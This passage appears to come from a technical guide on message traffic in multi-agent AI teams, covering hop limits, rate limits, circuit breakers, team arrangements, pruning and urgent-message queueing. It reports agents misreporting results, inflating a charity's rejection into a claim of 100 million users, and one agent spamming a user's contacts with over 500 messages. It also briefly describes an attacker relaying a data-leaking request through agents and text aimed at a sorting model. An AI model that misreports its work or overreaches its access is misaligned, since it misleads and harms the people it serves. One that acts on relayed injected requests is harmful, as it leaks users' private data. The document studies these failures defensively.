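The figure of 8.8 messages is an average. If all 39 readers answered every message, a three-hop limit would allow 60,880 messages, because it restricts the length of a chain but not the number of replies to each message. Each message also goes to 39 agents, so even the average cascade produces about 343 readings across the team.

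A hop limit can cut off useful chains. For example, a helper's warning may use two hops as it passes through a deputy and then the lead to reach the agent that runs the script. If the limit is three, the script agent's question back to the lead uses the last hop, and the software blocks the lead's answer. The software should notify the sender of a blocked message and hold the message where an operator can see it, because a silent block looks like a lost message.

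The count is also easy to lose. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker asked one agent to act as another's "onboarding buddy" and report back. The agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, and the questionnaire contained no trace of the attacker. If software treats such a message as new, the count returns to zero. The software should therefore continue the count from whatever prompted the agent to write, even when the agent starts a new conversation.

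A hop limit of three would have stopped Microsoft's relay after four agents instead of six, and those four would still have given away private data. Microsoft Research recommends hop limits along with rate limits and a quarantine for suspicious chains, but does not report testing them.

### Replies that nobody may answer automatically

Email had this problem long before agents did. If two people go on holiday and both leave an automatic reply, the first reply triggers the second, which triggers the first again. Under RFC 3834, a 2004 internet specification for automatic email responses, mail software should label its automatic replies and should not reply automatically to any message with that label.

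An agent team can't adopt the rule literally, because every message an agent sends is automatic, so the agents could never hold a conversation. But it can apply the rule to acknowledgements, thanks and status reports. The sender's software marks these messages as needing no reply, and the receiver's software stores them without waking the agent. If every reply to the 40-agent broadcast carries this mark, the expected total is 1 + 1.56, or about 2.6 messages, the same as with a hop limit of one.

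When software marks a message as an acknowledgement, it can hide a question or warning in the same message. For example, a helper might write, "Acknowledged, starting now. By the way, script 14 deletes records that have no backup." If the software marks this as an acknowledgement, nobody reads the warning in time. Helpers should send any question or warning separately, and an operator should check a sample of the marked messages for ones that needed an answer.

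### Stopping conditions

A stopping condition tells an agent when an exchange or a job is over. Missing stopping conditions are a common source of noise. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered. They first had the agent devise a way to track its replies, and finally restricted it to unread messages.

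A stopping condition that software can check is safer than an instruction to stop when the conversation is finished, because two agents may disagree about whether it is finished. For example, agents could stop when the script is on hold, when the tests have passed, or when the last two messages changed nothing in the shared task list. A maximum number of rounds is a useful backstop.

Background programs need an expiry time too, because they keep running after the agent has moved on. The software could end each one after an hour unless an agent renews it and gives a reason. This would have stopped both of Ash's monitoring programs. It would also end a backup that needs two hours, so the software should warn the agent before ending a program.

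Agents can also fail by stopping too early, which was half as common in the MAST data as not knowing when to stop. A strict limit on rounds may replace one failure with the other.

### Waiting longer between attempts

Exponential back-off doubles the wait before each new attempt. A helper that first waits one minute then waits two, four, eight and 16 minutes. The longer waits give an overloaded lead agent time to recover from a short disturbance.

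Each helper should wait a random length of time before sending its request. If 19 helpers lose contact with the lead at the same moment and each waits exactly 60 seconds, 19 requests arrive together. With a random delay of up to 60 seconds, one arrives about every three seconds. The software should generate the delay, because agents running on the same model might all pick the same one.

With the back-off waits above, the sixth attempt comes 31 minutes after the first, too late for a warning about a script due to run in ten minutes. A request with a deadline needs a cap on the wait, or a second route after the first failed attempt.

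Back-off also delays resends without removing them. Suppose the helpers in the retry storm above wait one minute before their first resend and two more before their second. Once requests wait more than three minutes in the queue, each one still produces three messages, and the lead still receives 24 messages a minute.

### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits resends, usually to a percentage of new requests. With a budget of 10%, helpers that together send eight new requests a minute may add only 0.8 resends a minute. The table shows the same five-minute pause under three policies, with a lead that answers ten messages a minute.

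| Policy | Waiting when the lead returns | Arriving per minute afterwards | What the queue does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resends | 40 | 8 | Clears in 20 minutes |
| Resends up to 10% of requests | 44 | 8.8 | Clears in about 37 minutes |
| Two resends per request | 96 | 24 | Grows by 14 a minute |

The budget has to fit within the lead's spare capacity. At 25%, messages would arrive as fast as the lead answers them, ten a minute, so the queue would never clear.

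The queue clears fastest without resends, but any message the network loses then stays lost. A 10% resend budget covers only some of the losses when the network is bad. If the network loses a fifth of the requests, half of those get no second attempt. The helpers also need a shared count, because with separate budgets, a helper that sends few requests could resend almost nothing, however serious its warning.

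### Rate limits and the blocked warning

The most direct protection against an agent that sends too many messages is a rate limit, which caps how many it may send in a given period. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an agent access to his iMessage account. According to Boyd, the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. A limit of ten messages an hour would have given him time to notice and disconnect it.

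The same limit can also block an important message. Suppose each helper in the migration may send ten messages an hour. One helper uses all ten on status updates between 10:00 and 10:40. At 10:41 it discovers that script 14 will delete customer records that have no backup. The limit works as designed and holds the helper's warning until 11:00, but the script runs at 10:50 and the company loses the records.

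Limits on each sender may not protect the receiver. Forty helpers that each stay within ten messages an hour can still send the lead agent 400 messages an hour. A limit on the lead's inbox prevents this, but the noisiest helpers may use up that limit before a quiet one has anything to report.

A limit works better if it treats different kinds of messages differently. The software can set a tight limit on acknowledgements and repeated updates, merge updates that exceed it into one, and keep a separate allowance for important requests. When it refuses a message, it should tell the sender when to try again. The system's capacity limited Anthropic's job queue, and the agents responded by sending requests 30 times a second.

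Slowing every message that spreads quickly would also slow some useful ones. On Microsoft's platform, one agent's manifesto about privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. A rule that held back every widely discussed post would have held back both this manifesto and the false claim about Charlie.

### Circuit breakers

When too many requests to an agent go unanswered, a circuit breaker opens and immediately rejects new ones so that the queue can shrink. After a set time, it lets one request through as a test. If the agent answers, the breaker closes and lets messages through normally again. Otherwise, it stays open for another period before the next test.

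A breaker can also limit the size of a cascade, for example by opening when one starting message has led to more than 20 messages in total. In the 20-agent team, about 3% of cascades would exceed that size but die out even without the breaker, so it would interrupt a few harmless discussions. In the 40-agent team, it would open for about 63% of cascades, nearly all of which would otherwise have kept growing. An operator can choose the threshold by replaying old logs and counting how many useful discussions each value would have cut short.

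While a breaker is open, it blocks all messages, including important requests. This is worst when the breaker protects the lead, because a lead with a full inbox is the agent most likely to have missed something. The breaker should therefore notify senders when it rejects their messages and never drop them silently. The helper with the warning about script 14 then knows at once that the lead will not see it, and can ask the agent that runs the script to wait.

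## Deciding which agents should message each other

Hop limits, rate limits and circuit breakers act on messages that agents are already sending. An operator can also decide in advance which agents can message each other and what each receives. In experiments, teams did better when someone divided up the work beforehand and when software removed repeated content. Cutting links or agents is riskier, because the only warning of a danger may come from an agent that was cut off.

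### Five ways to connect a team

If every agent can message every other, a team of *n* agents has

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

links. That is 45 links for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Other arrangements need far fewer.

| Arrangement | Links, 10 agents | Links, 1,000 agents | How a warning reaches the agent that can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 45 | 499,500 | Directly |
| Lead and helpers | 9 | 999 | Through the lead |
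| Chain | 9 | 999 | Through every agent in between |
| Shared board | 10 | 1,000 | When that agent looks it up |
| Subscription by topic | 10 | 1,000 | If its topic matches a subscription |

The number of messages that agents have to read matters more than the number of links between them, because an unused link adds no reading. If each of 1,000 agents broadcasts to all the others that it has finished a task, the team has to read 999,000 messages. If each agent instead posts the news on a shared board and looks up the five entries it needs, the team reads 5,000 entries.

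Having helpers report to a lead agent removes most of the links between agents but concentrates the messages on the lead. If 999 helpers each report every ten minutes, the lead receives about 100 messages a minute. At 100 tokens per report, these would fill a 200,000-token context window in 20 minutes.

Deputies can spread this load. With 31 deputies, each in charge of about 31 helpers, a deputy receives about three reports a minute. If each deputy sends a summary every ten minutes, the lead also receives about three messages a minute. But a helper's warning then reaches the lead only if the deputy includes it in the summary. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide based on experience rather than measurements, says that critical details often disappear after several such handovers.

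A chain has the most handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a warning, a warning passed from the first of ten agents to the last has a 0.95⁹, or about 63%, chance of surviving all nine. A chain suits work with a fixed order, such as writing, testing and releasing a program, but it doesn't suit passing on warnings.

With subscription by topic, agents choose their topics and a router delivers the matching messages. If 400 updates fall evenly into ten topics and each agent subscribes to two, each agent receives 80. A mislabeled message may not reach the agent that needs it. For example, a helper might file the warning about script 14 under "backups" when the agent that runs the script subscribes only to "scripts". Anthropic notes that a router that misclassifies or drops a message fails silently, because nothing crashes.

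The guide recommends starting with a lead agent and helpers for most purposes, and changing the arrangement only when specific problems appear. The comparison by Kim and colleagues gives no strong reason to start with anything more elaborate. The three structures in which agents exchanged messages solved similar shares of the tasks, though none carried heavy message traffic.

### Dividing up the work first

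*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* compares two ways of organising up to five coding agents on jobs of 20 small programming tasks. In some runs the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, and in others the agents chose their own and negotiated by message.

| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
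| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay caused by the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical team that chose its own tasks was slower than a single agent. These teams sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything, and their agents overwrote each other's files. Their one advantage was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones.

The researchers cite the teams that had assigned tasks as an example of central coordination. But the researchers assigned those tasks themselves, so no lead agent had to read reports or answer questions. The results support dividing work clearly, but they do not show how well a lead agent handles a large number of messages.

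Anthropic had a similar experience with its research system, in which a lead agent sends helper agents to search for information. *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's account of early versions, which started 50 helpers for simple questions and had agents "distracting each other with excessive updates". Anthropic dealt with this mainly by changing the prompts. The lead gave each helper an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

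In the migration example, the lead could tell each helper which tables it owns and ask it to report only when a script is ready, blocked or unsafe. If each of the 19 helpers then sends three reports, the lead receives 57 messages instead of 400.

### A shared database for 1,000 agents

In the 1,000-agent experiment of November 2026 that Martin describes, the helpers claimed tasks and logged results in the shared database, so not all the work had to pass through the lead's inbox. The database was an SQL database, which stores information in tables that programs can search, and it could handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. If two helpers try to claim the same task, such a database can accept one claim and refuse the other.

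The team received 60 statements to prove (Fermat's Last Theorem and 59 milestones), along with 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. Each agent worked in its own virtual machine and on its own code branch, under separate safety monitoring. It submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the earlier proof, which took 11 days, compared with 28.7 hours for the 1,000-agent team. According to Martin, early attempts at it broke down when the agents lost track of the project's progress and coordinated poorly. A platform called Prove2Me solved the problem. It kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it had been split into, so agents could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. It also kept each proof in a separate file, so agents did not edit the same ones.

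Both successes suggest that a large team needs a shared record of who is doing what. But one successful run is not enough to isolate the effect of the database, because the 1,000-agent team also had a newer model, many more agents and the 47 results from the earlier proof. Separate machines mattered too, since more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart when they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. To measure the effect of the database, researchers would have to repeat the run without it and keep everything else the same.

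Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a shared record. The proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so an agent can build on another's result without questioning it. No such checker exists for a note such as "nobody uses this table any more" in the migration's records.

A shared record also helps only if agents read it. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports on the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and documents. The agents wrote onboarding guides but did not direct new agents to them, and they rediscovered lessons they had already written down. They could search the Village's history, but they did not make it a regular part of their work.

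Errors in the agents' notes also grew. After a charity sent a polite, probably automated rejection, the agents recorded it as evidence that their online benefits checker was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

The Village suggests two precautions for a shared board, although it is not a controlled experiment and its agents often had open-ended goals. Software can fetch the relevant entries when an agent starts a task, rather than leaving the agent to search for them. Each entry can also link to the original message or test result so that readers can check it.

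Agents can also get stuck in a loop on the board, where one posts a finding, another adds a follow-up and the first responds to that. Anthropic recommends a stopping condition, such as ending the discussion after a set number of rounds with no new findings.

### Agents that avoid each other

A team can also have few conflicts because its agents barely work together. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared codebase. The researchers counted the pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged and measured how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

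In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but "only by hardly working together at all", with each agent mostly keeping to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both merged a high proportion of their pull requests and shared a substantial amount of code, but the games were poor with every model.

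Counting how often agents use each other's work would show that such a team is not coordinating well, which an operator might miss because the team has few conflicts and sends few messages.

The researchers also tried a prompt that assigned roles and another that made one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference. The agents had the same forum and codebase in every version, so the prompts didn't change whom they could reach. An operator who wants a real hierarchy may have to enforce it in the messaging software.

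Some work needs little messaging. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Using Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 were outside the code the separate agents had to search. Within that code, both methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both would have found more than either alone.

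### What pruning saves

Pruning removes links or agents that seem unnecessary. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes two methods. AgentPrune removes redundant links in a single pass, while AgentDropout removes agents and changes links from one round to the next. Neither method shortens the remaining messages.

*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) cites two methods that reportedly reduce token use. S²-MAD, a debate method that passes on only new content, reduces it by 94.5% in the best case, with little loss of accuracy. SupervisorAgent, which filters out inefficient steps during a run, reduces it by about 29.5%. Both figures are second-hand.

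*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that removing too many agents from a team can erase the accuracy gained from light pruning. The researchers pruned teams that answered six sets of test questions. Light pruning, which removed 20% of the agents and some links, cut token use by 25.1% and raised average accuracy from 89.63% to 90.71%. Removing 40% of the agents cut token use by 42.63%, but average accuracy fell to 88.71%. Most of the loss came from HumanEval, a programming test, where accuracy fell by 6.52 percentage points. The researchers suggest that agents with different roles contribute different code and different checks.

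Cutting more links did not always save more tokens. One setting removed more links than the best one but had lower accuracy and saved fewer tokens, partly because token use also depends on how long the remaining messages are.

These results probably make pruning look safer than it would be in a working team. In tests such as HumanEval, every agent receives the whole question, so removing an agent removes only one opinion. In the migration, pruning might remove the only agent that has read script 14.

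### The case against cutting messages

In a hidden-profile test, researchers divide facts among the members of a group so that the facts everyone has support the wrong choice, while facts that only one member has support the right one. Suppose every agent in the migration sees a report that last night's backup succeeded. One helper knows that the backup skipped the customer table, and another knows that script 14 deletes that table. An agent needs both facts to see that running the script could permanently erase the customer data.

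Anthropic tested four-agent groups on this problem 400 times per model, having them vote on decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy. Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models and nearly 100% for a single agent with all the facts. The other models' groups did worse than a coin toss would have, although tied votes counted as failures.

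These groups had only four members, so a flood of messages probably doesn't explain why the decisive fact failed to come out. If agents fail to share such a fact even in a small group, removing messages gives them fewer chances to share it. An operator also can't protect the right link in advance, because nobody knows which agent will find the danger. A filter that favours claims supported by several agents is especially harmful, since the decisive fact comes from only one.

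Limiting how many colleagues each agent hears has a predictable cost. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, consider a team of *N* agents in which each one hears *M* random colleagues per round. The probability of hearing the one colleague that has a particular fact is

*M* / (*N* − 1).

With *M* = 6, an agent's chance of hearing from a particular colleague in a given round is 40% in a team of 16 and about 10% in a team of 64. In the team of 16, an agent that needs one fact from each of three colleagues has a 4.4% chance of hearing all three in the same round. The researchers found that the share of missing facts reaching the agents that needed them closely followed this formula.

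Having all the agents report to a lead did not solve the problem. In the same study, leads that received ordinary messages from their helpers chose correctly in at most 5% of cases.

### Removing repeats without losing facts

Siboni and colleagues then tested a more selective way to cut messages. They built a router that knows which facts each agent started with. When an agent's message restates one of its own facts, the router forwards the original sentence and leaves out the agent's reasoning and answer. Each reader receives

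(facts that any sender has restated) − (facts the reader already has),

with one copy of each fact per round. The router recognises a restated fact by its rare words, so it needs no extra model calls.

The researchers compared the router with ordinary messaging, in which each agent read complete messages from six random colleagues. The router raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points across three sets of questions and two small models, and cut token use by 10% to 46%. In groups of 64 agents, an average of 3,641 tokens of facts arrived for each reader, and the router delivered only 85. On one set of questions, one small model's accuracy stayed between 80% and 86% as its groups grew from four agents to 64. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Luna gained 63 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 59.

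Most simpler ways to shorten the inbox failed:

- A random selection of facts, as long as the router's, was 68 to 86 points less accurate.
- Summaries by a language model, also as long as the router's inbox, gave an accuracy of 2% to 9%.
- Adding the senders' reasoning and answers to the router's facts cut accuracy from 88% to 44% with one model and to 54% with the other.

The senders' own wording did harm because they often argued for the wrong answer. A neutral paraphrase of each fact worked almost as well as the original.

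The study also gives direct evidence that repetition can hide important information. In a test with a single reader instead of a team, repeating each widely shared fact eight times lowered the accuracy of both small models. The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* had claimed such an effect without measuring it.

Several conditions favoured the router. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, and models that reason may cope better with repetition. The software also had a complete list of the relevant facts and who held them, but no such list exists for the migration. Planting a false fact in the test lowered accuracy, because the router does not check whether statements are true. Siboni and colleagues add that coding and planning may require agents to exchange intermediate results, which this router would leave out.

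Agents also have to share the facts they hold. In groups of every size, about a fifth of the deliveries each reader needed never happened because the agent with the fact had not yet mentioned it. A lead can also choose badly even when it has most of the facts. With the router, leads ended up with 81% to 91% of the facts that only one agent had held, but they were 16 to 45 points less accurate than a vote among equals.

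### What to put in a message

Short messages save reading time only if they include what the reader needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* gives the example of an order for an electrical connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can correctly say only that there is a 50% chance of a match. The agents learn nothing from each other's estimates, so they need to share the connector types to find out whether the delivery matches the order.

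The researchers tested 60 similar cases, each with several requirements. When agents sent their probabilities and software combined them in the best possible way, the team was right in 44 cases. When software forwarded the facts to a final reader, the team was right in all 60. In the migration, a helper should therefore write "the backup has no copy of the customer table" rather than "I am 70% confident that script 14 is safe".

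Asking first can shorten messages without this loss. Suppose one agent has a table of *K* yes-or-no entries and another needs one of them. If the first agent does not know which entry the other needs, it has to send all *K* bits. If the other agent asks first, the question takes about log₂ *K* bits and the answer takes one. When *K* is 1,024, the total is 11 bits instead of 1,024.

With a limit of 64 tokens, teams that asked first answered all 100 questions correctly, while teams that sent as many entries as would fit answered 74 correctly. A more compact code removed this advantage for tables of up to 64 entries, because the whole table then fit within the limit. Asking first also depends on the agent including a question in its message. A smaller model, Gemma, left out its question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than when software sent the entries automatically.

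Even a correct message can make its reader perform worse. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, define the value of a message as

value = gain − tax,

where the gain is how much the message could reduce the reader's errors and the tax is the extra error from having to process it. In one set-up, a large Qwen model advised a smaller one. Short messages raised the smaller model's accuracy from 63.3% to 77.5% when it had to find relevant code, but lowered it from 88.9% to 65.3% when it had to choose tools. With advice from GPT-5.4, GPT-4o mini improved from 80.3% to 100% on the tool tasks. The same kind of message can therefore help one team and harm another.

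Xie and colleagues also gave the same messages to eight models and scored whether each one picked the right target, such as a file, and the right action.

| Reader | Right target | Right target and action |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61.3% | 3.6% |

GLM-5 found the target as often as DeepSeek-R1 but often took the wrong action on it. The scoring may exaggerate this, because a model failed if it chose to read a file when the expected action was to edit it, and reading first can be sensible. The result still fits the earlier example of a lead that acknowledges a warning without stopping the script.

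Xie and colleagues designed a program to decide whether and how to send a message. On 300 code-finding steps, it reached 73.7% accuracy with 1,735 tokens per step, compared with 65.0% and 1,300 tokens for never sending, and 78.7% and about 3,235 tokens for always sending. The program saved nearly half the tokens of always sending but lost five percentage points of accuracy, which may be too much for a link that carries warnings.

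### A procedure for choosing an arrangement

No study has compared all five arrangements under heavy traffic, so an operator has to combine these results with a test of the actual team.

1. List the facts and decisions that each agent needs from others, and who is likely to have them. If the agents need nothing from each other, run them separately and combine their results at the end.
2. Divide up the work before the run, and tell each agent which events to report.
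3. Estimate the load on each inbox by multiplying the number of senders by the messages each sends per hour. In the migration, 19 helpers that report every ten minutes send the lead 114 messages an hour.
4. Choose the simplest arrangement that can carry that load. Start with a lead and helpers. If the lead's inbox is too full, move routine reports to a shared board, and add topics if different groups need different reports. Let everyone message everyone only in small groups that have to combine facts.
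5. Add direct links where a delay would be costly. Any helper that checks scripts should be able to message the agent that runs them as well as the lead, because a second route can rescue a run when the first fails.
6. Run a hidden-profile test. Give decisive facts to different agents and see whether the team acts on them, then give all the facts to a single agent. If the single agent succeeds and the team fails, communication is the problem. If both fail, a different arrangement is unlikely to help.
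7. To reduce traffic further, remove repeated content first, then links, and agents only as a last resort. Repeat the test after each change and whenever the team grows, and undo any cut after which the team misses more of the planted facts.

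## Getting urgent requests read and acted on

A warning that reaches the right inbox still fails unless the receiver notices it, reads it, accepts responsibility and acts before the deadline. Putting urgent messages first is an easy way to shorten the wait, as long as few messages are labeled urgent. Getting agents to read and act on them is harder. In recent experiments, agents often acted while a relevant request was still waiting for them, or read a request and did nothing about it. Software that blocked an action until the agent had read its messages worked well, and so did giving a named agent the authority to fix the problem.

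### How long an urgent message waits

Suppose a lead receives messages at random times, 5.4 a minute on average, and handles them one at a time. Each takes ten seconds on average, so the lead can handle six a minute. The gaps between messages and the handling times both follow exponential distributions, the usual assumption in queueing theory.

The lead keeps up overall, but messages sometimes arrive in bunches and have to wait. If *λ* is the arrival rate and *μ* the handling rate, the lead is busy for a share *ρ* = *λ*/*μ* = 0.9 of the time. When it takes messages in order of arrival, the mean wait is

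*W* = *ρ* / (*μ* − *λ*) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 minutes, or 90 seconds.

About 4.5% of messages wait more than five minutes.

Now suppose the lead takes urgent messages first but finishes the one in hand. A new urgent message finds the lead busy 90% of the time, and the message in hand then needs another ten seconds on average, which gives a mean delay of 9 seconds. The new message also waits for any urgent ones ahead of it. If *u* urgent messages arrive per minute and each waits *U* on average, *uU* of them are waiting at a typical moment, and each takes 1/*μ* to handle. So

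*U* = 9 seconds + (*u*/*μ*)*U*, which gives *U* = 9 seconds / (1 − *u*/*μ*).

For ordinary messages, the wait is *U* / (1 − *ρ*), or ten times as long in this example.

| Messages marked urgent | Urgent per minute | Mean wait, urgent | Mean wait, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 54 | 0.1 | 9 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Half | 2.7 | 16 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Nine in ten | 4.86 | 47 seconds | 474 seconds |
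| All | 5.4 | 90 seconds | – |

The average wait across all messages is 90 seconds in every row, because sorting adds no capacity. When few messages are marked urgent, those messages wait 81 seconds less and the others wait two seconds more. When nine in ten are marked urgent, a helper that forgets to label its message waits almost eight minutes. Every sender then has a reason to mark its own messages urgent, which makes the label even less useful. Process plants have the same problem when too many alarms are high priority.

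Giving urgent messages priority helps most when the reader is overloaded. If seven messages arrive each minute, the ordinary queue grows without limit, but urgent messages arriving at 0.1 a minute still wait only about ten seconds. In the earlier example of a lead that read 20 messages per step and reached the warning on the 21st, priority would have put the warning in the next batch.

Urgent messages still have to wait while the lead is running a long command. A five-minute command that comes up at random once an hour raises the mean wait for urgent messages from 9 seconds to about 22, and a warning that arrives just as the command starts waits the full five minutes. Long commands should run in the background, or the software should let a stop order interrupt them.

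### Who decides what is urgent

The sender can set a message's urgency, software can assign it based on a fixed list of message types, or a separate model can read every message and sort it by urgency.

| Who decides | Typical error | Opening for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| The sender | It sees only its own part of the work and misjudges the effect elsewhere | It marks everything urgent to get answers sooner |
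| Fixed types, such as "stop order" or "blocked" | A new kind of danger fits no type and goes out as routine | It sends a status update as a stop order |
| A sorting model | It misses a warning in mild words, or one that depends on a schedule it cannot see | The text imitates a warning or contains instructions aimed at the sorting model |

Senders know best what they found, but they also have the strongest reason to exaggerate it. When agents compete for the lead's time, the most insistent sender benefits most from an urgency label, much as whoever polled constantly benefited in Anthropic's job queue.

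Fixed message types are easier to enforce, because software can require a stop order to name a script and can check that the script exists and has not yet finished. A model that sorts messages is better at catching a warning that a helper adds to the end of an acknowledgement.

When a model sorts messages to decide what to read first, it is better to flag too many than too few, because false flags delay urgent messages much less than a missed flag does. Suppose six of the 324 messages an hour in the queue example are urgent. A model that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest flags about 38 messages an hour. The mean urgent wait rises by only one second, to ten, while a warning that the model misses waits about 100 seconds.

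But only about one in six of those flagged messages is urgent, so the lead can no longer take the flag to mean that it has to act. The software should keep two labels, a generous one that sets the reading order and a strict one for important requests that need an owner and an answer. The message type can set the default for both, and the sorting model can move a message up the reading order but never down. If a sender often misuses the strict label, an operator should review its messages rather than block them, since its next warning may be real.

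### Why a message in the context may not register

Long, irrelevant text harms strong models less than people often assume. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested four models on questions about who had moved which object where. The relevant facts were mixed into prose from books, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Arjmandi then shortened each text to a quarter of its length in two ways, once by removing only irrelevant prose and once by cutting out the middle, whatever it contained.

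| Model | Full text | A quarter left, facts kept | A quarter left, middle cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 95% | 31% |

Removing irrelevant text helped the weaker models and made almost no difference to the stronger two. Cutting the middle hurt all four, because the facts survived in fewer than 1% of the shortened texts. If an agent's software trims old context this way, the agent could keep its opening instructions and the latest updates but lose a warning that came between them. Summarising old context carries the same risk, so open requests belong in a separate list that is never trimmed or summarised.

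A model is more likely to miss a warning about a script among similar or conflicting messages than among prose from a book. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer text and asked five small open models for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one of the models still answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

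The contradictions caused most of the drop in accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were 97% to 100% accurate when the similar statements were all about other things, and 25% to 52% accurate when at least one gave a different code for the river. Liu could not separate the two effects in longer texts because they all contained a contradiction.

The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each piece of its input. The weights add up to 1, so the right statement, with score *s*, gets a share

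*a* = *e*ˢ / (*e*ˢ + the sum of *e* to the power of every other score).

A thousand irrelevant words with low scores add little to the denominator of this fraction, but a few that score almost as high as the relevant words add a lot. In Liu's data, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, compared with 2% to 8% for the length of the text. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the link may not be causal.

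*The First Drop of Ink* found a related pattern in larger models, with up to 80 billion parameters, and texts of 128,000 tokens. The researchers replaced some of the filler with passages that were on the topic of the question but did not contain the answer. With one model and set of questions, the first 10% of such passages caused 58% of the total loss of accuracy. Suppose a misleading passage draws *r* times as much attention as filler, and a share *p* of the passages are misleading. In a long text, the right passage then keeps roughly

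1 / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

of the attention it would otherwise get. If *r* is 30, the first 10% leaves it with about a quarter. Removing some of the misleading passages therefore helps little unless almost none remain.

The two studies disagree about length. In *The First Drop of Ink*, filtering helped mainly because it made the text shorter, whereas Liu found that length alone reduced accuracy hardly at all. *The First Drop of Ink* tested answering a question from a set of passages, which demands more than Liu's task of looking up a code. Liu also cast doubt on a 2025 experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the gaps it left, and still found that performance fell. In Liu's lookup task, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it, so the gaps themselves seem to do harm.

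The number of items a model has to process at once may matter more than their length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models did worse as the number of items grew, but padding each item with irrelevant text made little difference.

For the migration, this suggests that one old note that "script 14 passed all checks" is more likely to keep the lead from acting on a warning about that script than 400 updates about other scripts. When the software receives a warning about a script, it should mark earlier statements about that script as out of date and show the lead the warning in a separate turn. Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than today's best, so an operator should test both measures with planted warnings.

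### Requests that arrive but go unread

An agent cannot consider a message that has not yet entered its context. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared a single agent that served several people with a team in which each person had a separate agent. The study used 77 scenarios across four environments and tested up to five models in each environment: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. People's wishes competed for a limited resource but left room for compromise. The table gives the results for Opus 5, then Sonnet 5.

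| Environment | Score | One agent for everyone | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, out of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Four people want code changes merged before a release | Value merged, out of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
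| 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking | Orders that honour one person's particular request | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

In the computing environment, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only cause. Adding a lead raised the score at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, the teams of four and eight scored higher than the single agent.

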